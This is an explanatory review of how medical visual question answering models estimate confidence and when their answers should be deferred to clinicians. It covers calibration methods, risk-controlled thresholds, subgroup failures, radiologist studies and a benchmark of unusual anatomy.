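| Semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.222 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.247 |

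With BiomedCLIP, the ECE of semantic entropy fell from 0.376 to 0.008, which would be close to perfect calibration. The medical version of Qwen2-VL did much worse, and Padhi and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data in its training may be the reason.

### Whether the grounding score did the work

The fitted values give a reason to doubt that BiomedCLIP's assessment of the image produced this result. T was 0.1 and C was 0.2 for all four agreement measures. With T at 0.1, the formula raises the grounding score to the tenth power, which brings most scores close to zero. The table shows the confidence when all 20 answers agree perfectly.

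| Grounding score | Score to the tenth power | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 0.228 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.549 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.200 |

A grounding score of 0.5 adds at most 0.001 to the constant. Unless BiomedCLIP gives very high scores, nearly every answer ends up with a confidence of about 0.2. (The formula can also produce values above 1, which are not valid probabilities.) If LLaVA-Med gets about 20% of the questions right under the researchers' scoring, the ECE may be low mostly because the constant matches the average accuracy.

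This is an inference from the published settings, since the paper doesn't list individual scores, but several of its other results are consistent with it. Padhi and colleagues note that LLaVA-Med gets most Slake questions wrong and that only two or three inputs have confidence above 0.5. The four agreement measures started with ECEs from 0.031 to 0.426 and all finished between 0.004 and 0.008, as they would if agreement no longer had much influence.

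The comparison without grounding also points to an accuracy of about 20%. For three of the four measures, it too used a T of 0.1, which pushes most scores close to 0. When all confidence scores are near 0, ECE is close to the accuracy, and the three ECEs were between 0.201 and 0.222. That version had no constant to move its scores back up to 0.2, which put it at a disadvantage unrelated to the image.

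A program that ignored the image and gave every answer a confidence of 0.2 would be a fairer comparison. If LLaVA-Med's overall accuracy were 20%, this program would have an ECE of about 0.005 on random splits of this size, as good as the results with BiomedCLIP.

The evidence is somewhat better for Llama 3.2 Vision. With semantic entropy, its fitted T was 0.3, which turns a grounding score of 0.9 into 0.70 instead of 0.35, so the score has more influence. The ECE was 0.010. But C was again 0.2, and very few answers had high confidence in this case too.

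The grounding score may still be useful for ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference between 0.200 and 0.201 counts as much as one between 0.2 and 0.9. The tiny additions might separate right answers from wrong ones well, or not at all. Padhi and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show which.

The prompt for the two grounding models that reply in words is also weak because it includes the image and LLaVA-Med's answer but not the question. Without the question, the models can check a full sentence such as "The liver is on the left side of the image", but not a bare "Yes" or an organ's function given only as "Breathe".

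### Reading confidence from the model's internal states

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues took a different approach, starting with the two small models they had trained on Slake using reinforcement learning. That training required the models to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 but didn't reward them for giving accurate scores.

Stated confidence became useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the training run that the researchers examined in detail, Qwen3-VL-2B gave 100% confidence to 1,060 of the 1,061 English test answers, and MedGemma 1.5 4B gave it to all 1,061. Their average accuracy was 63.9% and 67.7%, respectively.

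MedGemma's confidence seems to have settled at a value other than 100% in some of the other runs, because its ECE averaged 0.229 over three runs, and a constant confidence of 100% would give about 0.32. Its confidence was no more informative in those runs, as the average AUROC was 0.506, where chance is 0.5.

An obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence during training. One such method, RLCR, uses

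reward = result − (confidence − result)²,

where the result is again 1 or 0. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40, so honesty pays. But after this training, both models used only two confidence figures, 0 and 100. These still carried some information, with AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.771, but they can't distinguish a slightly doubtful answer from a very doubtful one.

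The researchers' own method, DualRead, leaves the trained model alone and estimates confidence from its internal states, the numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question normally.
2. The software feeds the question, image and answer back through the model in one pass and records its internal states.
3. A small network estimates the chance of a right answer from the state just before the answer begins.
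4. A second estimate uses the state after the answer is complete, together with the states of the image patches. Patches whose states are most similar to the answer's count most.
5. Temperature scaling corrects each estimate, and the software averages the two on the log-odds scale, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

If the two corrected estimates are 0.90 and 0.60, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. The average is 1.30, which converts back to a confidence of 0.79.

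On Slake, DualRead reached an AUROC of 0.952 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.947 for MedGemma, with an ECE below 0.04 for both. With DualRead, only about 0.5% of Qwen's answers to open-ended questions were both wrong and given a confidence of 90% or more. The models' internal states evidently contained information about which answers were right that was missing from their stated confidence. Repeated answers also contained some of this information, as agreement with eight sampled answers gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.831.

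Part of this success may come from Slake's repetitive questions. The researchers trained the small networks on Slake's training questions, which share their wording with the test questions. They also scored answers by exact match, under which nearly every answer to some kinds of question counts as wrong. A network could therefore do well by learning which questions the model's answers are usually marked wrong on.

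Two results are consistent with this. The estimate made before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.926 for Qwen, so most of the information was available without the answer. AUROC was also higher on open-ended questions (0.973), where exact match is less reliable, than on closed-ended ones (0.841). Comparing these results with those of a program that uses only the question's wording would show how much of the 0.952 comes from this shortcut.

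### An image-swap test of confidence

Xie and colleagues tested whether DualRead's confidence responds to the image. For each question, they looked for another Slake image with the same question but a different correct answer. This avoids a problem with the image swap by Zafar and colleagues, which could pair answers to two different questions.

They then kept only the cases in which the model was right with the original image and wrong with the replacement. The score is the share of these cases in which confidence was higher for the original, with ties counted as half, so confidence that ignores the image scores 0.5. In effect, the score is an AUROC that compares only answers to the same question, so neither the wording nor the general difficulty of a question can raise it.

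In a stricter version, they kept only the cases in which the model gave the same answer for both images. Suppose the model is asked whether the lung is healthy and answers "Yes" for both a healthy lung and a diseased one. The question and answer are identical, so only the image can explain a change in confidence.

| Confidence score | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen, same answer | MedGemma | MedGemma, same answer |
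|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after reinforcement learning | 0.516 | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| SAPLMA | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| DualRead | 0.784 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.786 |

SAPLMA is an older, simpler method that reads a single internal state from the middle layers of the network. DualRead did clearly better than stated confidence and somewhat better than SAPLMA for Qwen, but the two were almost equal for MedGemma. Each score is based on only about 110 cases, or about 75 in the stricter version, drawn from about 60 original images.

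The test measures only whether confidence rises or falls, not by how much. A fall from 80% to 79% counts as much as one from 80% to 10%, although only the larger fall would alert a doctor. Still, the test gives good evidence that DualRead's score on Slake isn't based on the wording alone.

### What happens outside Slake

The researchers also applied DualRead to 4,584 questions from six other medical datasets without refitting anything. The table compares it with SAPLMA and the stated confidence of the models before reinforcement learning.

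| Model and confidence score | AUROC on Slake | Average AUROC on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, original model, stated | 0.579 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 |
| MedGemma, original model, stated | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| MedGemma, SAPLMA | 0.942 | 0.687 |
| MedGemma, DualRead | 0.947 | 0.647 |

DualRead lost about 30 points of AUROC. SAPLMA also fell sharply but did better than DualRead for both models. The original Qwen model's stated confidence ranked its answers better than DualRead ranked those of the trained model. The two models gave different answers, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a method fitted on Slake may offer little advantage elsewhere.

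Calibration also got worse. DualRead's ECE for Qwen rose from 0.031 on Slake to an average of 0.217, which was still much lower than the original model's 0.438.

VQA-RAD is the most informative comparison because, like Slake, it contains radiology images and short answers. For Qwen, agreement among eight sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.728 for DualRead. For MedGemma, DualRead had a slightly higher AUROC than the best method using eight samples, 0.756 compared with 0.746.

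DualRead's AUROC for Qwen was only 0.554 on VQA-RAD's open-ended questions alone. Qwen got about 37 of those 236 questions right, and DualRead gave about 17 of the wrong answers a confidence of 90% or more.

On other datasets, the image-swap test can't reliably show whether confidence still responds to the image. Few of them ask the same question about many images, and the researchers warn that the test is weak with fewer than 30 independent images. DualRead's scores ranged from 0.511 to 0.806 and varied widely between training runs.

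### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what they require and how they behave when the questions differ from those used for fitting.

| Method | Labelled answers | Access to the model | Work per question | On different questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of stated confidence | 100–200 per question type | Text only | None beyond the answer | Same ranking as raw confidence; corrected figures may be wrong |
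| Platt scaling of agreement | 100–200 per question type | Text only | 10–20 short answers | Same ranking as raw agreement; corrected figures may be wrong |
| Two-input formula with VASE | 100–200 per question type | Text only | 20 short answers, half with an altered image | Little change across three mainly radiology datasets |
| Two-input formula with yes/no gap | Probably similar | Token probabilities | None beyond the raw confidence | No results |
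| Grounding formula of Padhi and colleagues | About 212 | Text only, plus a grounding model | 20 answers and a check of each | No results without refitting |
| DualRead | Slake's 4,919 training questions | Internal states | One extra pass | AUROC falls from about 0.95 to 0.65 |

A hospital that uses a closed commercial model cannot access its internal states and often cannot get token probabilities, which rules out DualRead and the yes/no gap. Agreement among ten or more answers to the same question, corrected with Platt scaling, is a sensible starting point. VASE is worth testing if the model nearly always repeats the same answer, because agreement then varies little from question to question.

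A hospital that runs its own model could try reading the model's internal states, but it would need thousands of labelled questions like those it would ask the model. The VQA-RAD results are a strong argument against fitting such a method on Slake and then using it on the hospital's scans.

Even Platt scaling can leave confidence too high when the questions are harder than those it was fitted on. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's sampling-based confidence averaged 95% on Slake, where its accuracy was 62%, and 90% on VQA-Med, where its accuracy was 41%. A correction fitted on Slake would lower the 95% to about 62%. With a slope like the one in the earlier example, it would lower the 90% on VQA-Med to about 58%, roughly 17 points above the model's accuracy there.

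The two-input formula may cope better when questions get harder, since VASE scores can rise and lower the confidence estimate. Byun and colleagues found that the formula's performance depended fairly little on which of their three datasets they used to fit it. They didn't test it on a hospital's own questions, so a hospital would still need 100 to 200 labelled answers of its own to check the result.

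## Deciding which answers a clinician must review

The usual rule for acting on a confidence score is to set a threshold. The system accepts an answer without review if the model's confidence is above the threshold and otherwise defers the question to a clinician. Where to set the threshold depends on how much clinician time reviews take and how much harm errors could cause.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

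Suppose that reviewing an answer costs 1 unit, such as a minute of a radiologist's time, and that an uncaught error costs 10. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

10 × (1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9.

In general, the threshold is 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost). If an uncaught error costs 100, the threshold rises to 0.99.

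This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If clinicians catch only 80% of errors, perhaps because the model's answer influences them, a review prevents less harm and the threshold drops to 0.875.

A model might report 0.95 confidence in every answer but be right only 65% of the time. Every answer would clear the 0.9 threshold, so clinicians would review nothing, and 350 errors would get through in 1,000 answers. The expected loss per answer would appear to be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 but would actually be 10 × 0.35 = 3.5, compared with 1 for reviewing every answer.

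Recalibration would lower the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.65, and every answer would go to a clinician at a cost of 1. Reviewing every answer saves no time, but it prevents the 350 errors, so calibration matters for safety even when AUROC stays the same.

However, the rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold they fall on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper on this type of rule, points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

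A model can be useful without recalibration if its correct answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones. Suppose its answers at 0.99 confidence are right 95% of the time and those at 0.95 are right 65% of the time. Both scores are too high, but a hospital with labelled examples can set the threshold at 0.97 and accept only the first group without review.

Calibration is still valuable if some errors are more serious than others. The hospital might assign a weight of 2 to a wrong answer about the scanning plane and 100 to a missed tumour, which gives confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99. It can apply these thresholds directly if the model's confidence is calibrated, but if the confidence only ranks answers well, the hospital needs enough labelled answers to find the right cutoff for each weight.

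### Coverage, selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

Two numbers describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all answers

selective risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers.

The table shows 100 answers from an invented model. The last column charges 1 for each review and 10 for each accepted error.

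| Accept if confidence is at least | Accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept none | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 100 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 90 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 7 | 50% | 14% | 120 |
| 0.92 | 80 | 19 | 80% | 24% | 210 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 300 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Here, risk rises from 5% at 20% coverage to 30% at full coverage. Taking the model's confidence literally and applying the 0.9 rule would mean accepting 80 answers at a total cost of 210, more than twice the cost of reviewing everything. The best threshold, 0.99, saves only 10% compared with reviewing everything.

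Selective risk is an average, so it can be low even when one group of accepted answers has a high error rate. A hospital that tolerates 15% risk would choose the 0.95 threshold, which adds 30 answers, six of them wrong. Accepting those 30 answers costs 60, while reviewing them would cost 30.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, measured these curves for models that answer questions about everyday photographs. The best models were over 70% accurate, but with their own probabilities as the measure of confidence, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a 1% risk of error. Training a separate component to predict whether an answer was right raised one model's coverage at that risk from 6.8% to 15.6%. Temperature scaling would not have helped, because it changes neither the curve nor AUROC.

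### Guarantees from labelled cases

A threshold that looks safe on a set of labelled answers may have been lucky. Risk control is a way to allow for this. The version that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learn then Test* can be applied to deferral as follows:

1. Choose the tolerated risk, say 10%, and the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, say 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds, from strictest to most lenient, before looking at the labelled answers.
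3. For the strictest threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors. Calculate the chance of so few errors if the true risk were 10%.
4. If that chance is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Test the next one, and stop at the first failure.
5. Use the most lenient threshold that passed. If none passed, there is no guaranteed threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 400 labelled answers:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed risk | Chance of so few errors at 10% true risk | Result |
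|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.8% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 28% | Fail |

The hospital should use a threshold of 0.97, which accepts 37.5% of the answers. The 0.95 threshold also has an observed risk below 10%, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a true risk above 10%.

A threshold chosen without this test can easily exceed the risk limit on other questions. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, thresholds chosen only because their observed risk was at most 20% did so in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for thresholds that passed a formal test.

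Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a simple version, a tester takes 99 labelled cases and notes the probability the model gave to each correct answer. If the tenth lowest is 0.15, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. As long as the new case resembles the labelled ones, its correct answer has at most a 10% chance of falling below that cutoff.

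Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, warn against accepting an answer just because it is the only one in the set. For a yes/no question, a system could return both answers 90% of the time and only the wrong answer the other 10%. Its sets would contain the right answer the required 90% of the time, but whenever it returned just one answer, that answer would be wrong. Risk control is better suited to deferral because it limits errors among the accepted answers.

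### Why an average guarantee can fail

Both methods assume that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of patients, scanners and questions. Even when this assumption is true, the guarantee holds only on average.

Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers, 950 about images from an old scanner and 50 about images from a new one. If 8% of the first group and 40% of the second are wrong, there are 76 + 20 = 96 errors, and the overall risk is 9.6%. This is within the 10% limit, but patients examined on the new scanner are poorly protected. If the new scanner later produces half the images, the risk rises to 24% and the guarantee no longer holds.

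Mehrtens and colleagues found both problems in practice. Their conformal sets for skin lesions met the target overall, but contained the right answer too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for every other condition, including melanoma. With pathology slides, the guarantee held for the clinics that supplied the training images but failed at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. The guarantee also failed when the proportion of tumours changed, even though the images came from the original clinics.

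Deferring more answers to a clinician can make the remaining answers less accurate for some groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. As the confidence threshold for answering rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the group with the worst results sometimes fell. The model was confidently wrong about this group, so a stricter threshold removed the group's correct answers first.

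### What local labels can buy

Labelling answers takes clinicians' time, so a hospital needs to know how many labels a guarantee requires and how best to use them. *Adapt or Calibrate?* is the most direct test of this on Slake. The researchers used Slake's English and Chinese test questions, PathVQA, and GMAI-MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark covering more than 40 clinical tasks. They kept half of each dataset as a pool of "local" labels and measured results on the other half.

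They compared nine confidence scores on five general-purpose models. The main one, BICR, comes from a small network that reads a model's internal states. The researchers first trained it on questions about everyday photographs, then tried three ways of using it on medical questions:

- With no local labels, accept any answer with a score of at least 0.8.
- Use all the local labels to find a threshold that passes the risk test.
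- Use half the labels to train the network again on medical questions, and the other half to find the threshold.

The fixed cutoff was unreliable. With BICR and a similar score, InternalInspector, it accepted at least one answer in 28 cases. The risk exceeded 20% in 12 of those cases and reached 72.3% in one.

The table gives the coverage that the other two approaches could guarantee at 20% risk on Slake with BICR. Each figure is an average over five random selections of labels, with coverage counted as 0 for any selection where no threshold passed.

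| Model | Accuracy | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, retrained | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
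| All five, one shared threshold | 60.9% | 0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

With 1,000 labels, retraining increased coverage for every model that had any. With 500, it greatly reduced coverage for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose original score was already good. Retraining left only 250 labels for testing the threshold, too few to prove much. Using a quarter of the 500 labels for retraining instead of half raised coverage with the shared threshold from 9.8% to 14.5%.

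Using half of the 1,000 labels for Platt scaling instead of retraining raised coverage with a shared threshold to 15.0%, because it put the five models' scores on a common scale. For a single model, Platt scaling can't improve on using all the labels to set the threshold, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

The other datasets were harder. With 2,500 labels and a shared threshold, retrained BICR achieved 11.4% coverage on PathVQA, where no score achieved any guaranteed coverage without retraining. On GMAI-MMBench, retrained BICR achieved 9.3%, compared with 5.0% for the best score that wasn't retrained.

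A 20% risk is also very high for medicine. At that limit, accepting an answer without review is worthwhile only if one error is preferable to five reviews. At 10% risk, the best single-model result on Slake was 26.9%, and no shared threshold passed with an even split of the labels. At 5% risk, no threshold passed for any model on any dataset.

### Limits of the Slake guarantees

The coverage figures depend on which results are treated as independent. When the researchers treated the five models' answers to one question as five separate results, BICR's guaranteed coverage without retraining appeared to be 26.9%. Counting each question once reduced it to 6.0%. *PathoSafe*, a study of automated microscopy, similarly found that a guarantee calculated by treating cells from the same slide as independent held in only 20% of repeated tests.

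Slake's questions also share images, and every image in the researchers' test half appeared among the labelled questions too. The main figures therefore apply to new questions about familiar images, but a hospital mostly gets new images. When the researchers counted each image as one piece of evidence, coverage with a shared threshold and 1,000 labels fell from 37.6% to 30.6% with retraining, and from 6.8% to 0% without it. They counted 180 images, although Slake's test set has 96. If they counted some images once per language, even these lower figures are too optimistic.

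The accepted answers were mostly about simple matters. The researchers sorted Slake's question types by how much harm an error could do, using categories that a language model drafted and no clinician checked. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the dataset but only 5.3% of the answers that BICR could accept at 20% risk. The models were right on 79.3% of low-harm questions and 43.3% of high-harm ones. A hospital could automate a third of its questions but would still have to review most of the high-harm ones.

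Some of the gain from retraining came from the wording of the questions. A simple program that used the question and its category, but not the image or the answer, ranked Slake answers better than BICR before retraining, with an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.695. Retraining raised BICR's AUROC to 0.835. Combining the program with the original BICR score gave 29.2% coverage, so retraining added about eight percentage points beyond what the wording explained.

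A language model marked the answers, and it agreed with a non-expert human on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers. Most of its mistakes were in rejecting good answers, so the coverage figures are slightly too low. The researchers didn't test LLaVA-Med or any other medical model.

### When no useful threshold exists

Sometimes no threshold is worth using. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models whether brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and how confident the models were. The study used 1,206 slices from patients treated for brain tumours and 2,682 from healthy volunteers.

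For the tumour patients, no threshold held the error rate at or below 5% for any of the models, even when the researchers chose it after seeing the results. With a 10% limit, 24.4% of the slices could be kept for Gemma-4-12B and no more than 2.5% for any other model. Some of the errors may come from the labels, which the researchers derived from tumour outlines instead of a radiologist's reading of each slice. But when they rechecked four of the models using only large lesions and clearly separate normal slices, there was still no threshold that met the 5% limit for any of them.

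Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't fix this. Across both groups of people, Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers had an average confidence of 0.970 when wrong and 0.969 when right. Its "no" answers averaged 0.905 either way. A threshold on such a score mostly separates "yes" from "no", and how often each is right depends on how common tumours are. About 70% of the patients' slices showed an abnormality, and 17% of the model's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices showed one, 81% of the "yes" answers would be wrong.

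Testing on healthy people alone would be misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on the volunteers without deferring any answers, because it rarely answered "yes". It also missed more than half of the abnormal slices from patients.

If no threshold passes, clinicians should review every answer. Raising the tolerated risk until a threshold passes would defeat the purpose of the limit, which was based on the consequences of errors. The hospital can try another confidence score, since *Answer or Defer?* tested only stated confidence, or it can accept answers without review only for question types that pass when tested separately. If neither works, the model saves no review time, and the hospital may decide not to use it.

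### Setting up deferral at a new site

Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that an AI tool's performance belongs to the combination of the tool and the hospital. They recommend testing on local data, adjusting thresholds where necessary, and continuing to monitor the tool after deployment. For a VQA system, the steps could be:

1. **Collect local labels.** Take questions that clinicians really ask, from as many different patients as possible, and have experts settle the right answers. Awais and Rehman suggest adding extra examples of important cases, which helps when checking rare diseases. But a threshold tested on that enriched set applies to the enriched mix, so the main test needs the hospital's usual mix of cases.
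2. **Set the tolerated risk.** Base it on the cost of a review and of an error, before looking at the results. If an error costs 10 reviews, no identifiable group of accepted answers should have a risk above 10%.
3. **Choose the threshold.** Run the risk test with the model version, prompt and confidence score that clinicians will use. With a few hundred labels, spend them all on the threshold. With 1,000 or more, it may be worth using some to improve the score, but no answer should serve both purposes.
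4. **Check subgroups.** Repeat the test by disease, scanner, hospital and type of question. Even with no errors, it takes 29 accepted answers to show that a group's risk is below 10% with 95% assurance. With one error, it takes 46. If a group has too few labels or fails the test, defer all its questions.
5. **Monitor the accepted answers.** Clinicians see the deferred answers anyway, but errors among accepted ones can go unnoticed. Awais and Rehman suggest looking at disagreements and safety incidents, which can reveal new kinds of failure. Estimating the error rate also requires a random sample. If clinicians check 100 accepted answers a month and the true risk is 10%, they will find 16 or more errors only about 4% of the time, so that many is a reason to investigate.
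6. **Refit after changes.** A new scanner, imaging protocol, patient mix or model version can invalidate the threshold. Send all affected questions to clinicians until the threshold has passed again on fresh labels.

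## Evidence from clinical settings and the rules that apply

Sending an answer to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician catches the mistakes in it. Benchmarks test the model alone, so they can't measure how often that happens. The recent studies with radiologists described here mostly involve software that drafts whole reports, so they provide only indirect evidence about visual question answering.

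A drafting tool writes many unprompted statements, and the radiologist has to check each one and look for anything the draft left out. A VQA system gives one answer to one question. Single-purpose detection software only marks a suspected finding, such as a collapsed lung, and leaves the wording to the radiologist. A good result for one kind of software may not hold for the others.

### Studies of report drafting

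*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) comes closest to routine care. It tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, on patients as they came in. Two junior radiologists reported on each patient separately, one by editing the model's draft and the other without it. A senior radiologist revised the reports before they went into clinical use.

The study found that the drafts improved the quality of the junior radiologists' reports. When experts compared reports written with and without AI, three or more of them preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases, a favourable but modest result. When they compared unedited drafts with radiologists' reports, three or more preferred the draft in only 30% of cases, which suggests that the editing matters a good deal.

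Most of the other results concern time. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported spending 26.25 minutes on a CT scan and its report without AI and 13.13 minutes with it. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the radiology company announced a similar saving of 49% (95% interval, 43% to 54%) from a pilot study. Preliminary data for Cognita CXR, another tool that drafts chest X-ray reports, showed a smaller gain, an 18% improvement in efficiency (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*).

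A radiologist can save time by typing less or by looking less carefully, and a time measurement alone doesn't distinguish the two. The radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* said they reviewed each case carefully themselves and missed nothing. They might not be as careful when many patients are waiting. The paper calls its findings preliminary and leaves accuracy and safety to separate studies.

Some of the saving may also come from the format of the report. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) had participants read the same chest X-rays three times, first writing free text, then filling in a structured form, and finally correcting a form that AI had already filled in. Efficiency changed abruptly when participants moved to the empty form, before any AI was involved. Accuracy improved only in the last session, when they saw the AI's predictions. *Reasoning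 Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reduced the effect of format by giving radiologists standard section headings in the comparison without AI, and still found substantial time savings.

The gaze study used the same order for everyone, so practice could explain part of the improvement, although two weeks passed between sessions and nobody received feedback. *Astra* (2026) describes a better-designed study of a tool that drafts CT reports. Each radiologist drafted reports for 40 scans, half with AI and half without, then swapped the conditions after two weeks. Because of the swap, practice affects both conditions about equally. Senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which had involved AI.

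Harrison.ai also reports that, on average across 14 kinds of finding, its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. Radiologists would miss far fewer if they accepted all of these, but the figure doesn't show how many they would accept or how many false findings the drafts would add.

### When the AI is wrong

In the gaze study, the AI alone was more accurate than the readers who used it. The readers must therefore have overridden its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones, which means that on average they relied on it too little.

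The opposite problem is over-reliance, also called automation bias, in which a doctor accepts wrong advice that she would have rejected or never considered on her own. An average can hide this problem. The table shows an invented study of 100 cases, 10 of which the AI gets wrong.

| Correct decisions | AI right (90 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
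| Doctor with AI | 88 | 2 | 90 |

The AI raises the doctor's overall accuracy from 80% to 90%, but lowers it from 60% to 20% in the cases where the AI is wrong. A study that reports only overall accuracy (the last column) would make her look like a much better safeguard than she is, because her accuracy when the AI is wrong matters most for deferral.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than 10 report-drafting models, asking whether radiologists risk diluting their expertise by accepting mediocre drafts. Hong has found that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they still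 sometimes invent findings.

Time savings and favourable ratings can't show whether a doctor would check doubtful answers more closely if the model displayed a confidence score. Readers in the chest X-ray reasoning study praised the model for expressing uncertainty in difficult cases, but their praise doesn't show that its uncertain statements were wrong more often than its confident ones.

A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same answers but show confidence scores to only one group. The answers would include both high-confidence and low-confidence errors. The scores might help doctors catch the low-confidence errors but make them more likely to accept the high-confidence ones. The net effect would depend on how many of each the model makes. For a model such as Qwen3-VL-8B, whose repeated answers nearly always agree, most would be high-confidence errors.

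### A test on unusual anatomy

Some errors are so rare that neither benchmark scores nor confidence scores reveal them. Mayer and colleagues built AdversarialAnatomyBench to look for such errors. It has 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one, and 100 images of typical anatomy for comparison. The images come from seven sources, including X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound.

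The questions are simple, such as how many kidneys there are or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on, so a model can't fail for lack of specialist knowledge. The textbook answer is wrong for every unusual image.

The 25 models averaged 71% on typical images and 28% on unusual ones. The table shows some of these models and three medical students who answered the same questions. The last column is the share of unusual images for which the answer given fit typical anatomy.

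| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Typical answer to unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83.0% | 27.1% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
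| Lingshu-7B | 42.9% | 11.1% | 36.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model on typical images and scored close to the students, but it got only a quarter of the unusual images right. When shown a fused kidney, the models answered that there were two separate kidneys 96% of the time.

MedGemma scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy and four points lower on unusual anatomy. With 100 images in each group, the four-point difference could be chance, but the medical training clearly didn't help with the unusual images. Model size didn't help either. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, got 25.0% of the unusual images right, and the largest, with 235 billion, got 25.9%.

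Telling the eight models that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of seven by 4 to 14 points and lowered the other's by 6. When Mayer and colleagues falsely told models to expect unusual anatomy, the models began to fail on the typical images instead. In both cases, the text seems to have influenced the answers more than the images did, so the higher scores may not mean that the models analyzed the images more closely.

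The problem would barely change a model's score on an ordinary benchmark. If 1% of a test set showed unusual anatomy, GPT-5's overall accuracy would be 0.99 × 79.9% + 0.01 × 43.9% = 79.5%, 0.4 points below its score on typical images. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common type of fused kidney. Even if all 96 of Slake's test images showed kidneys, each from a different person, the expected number of horseshoe kidneys would be 0.2.

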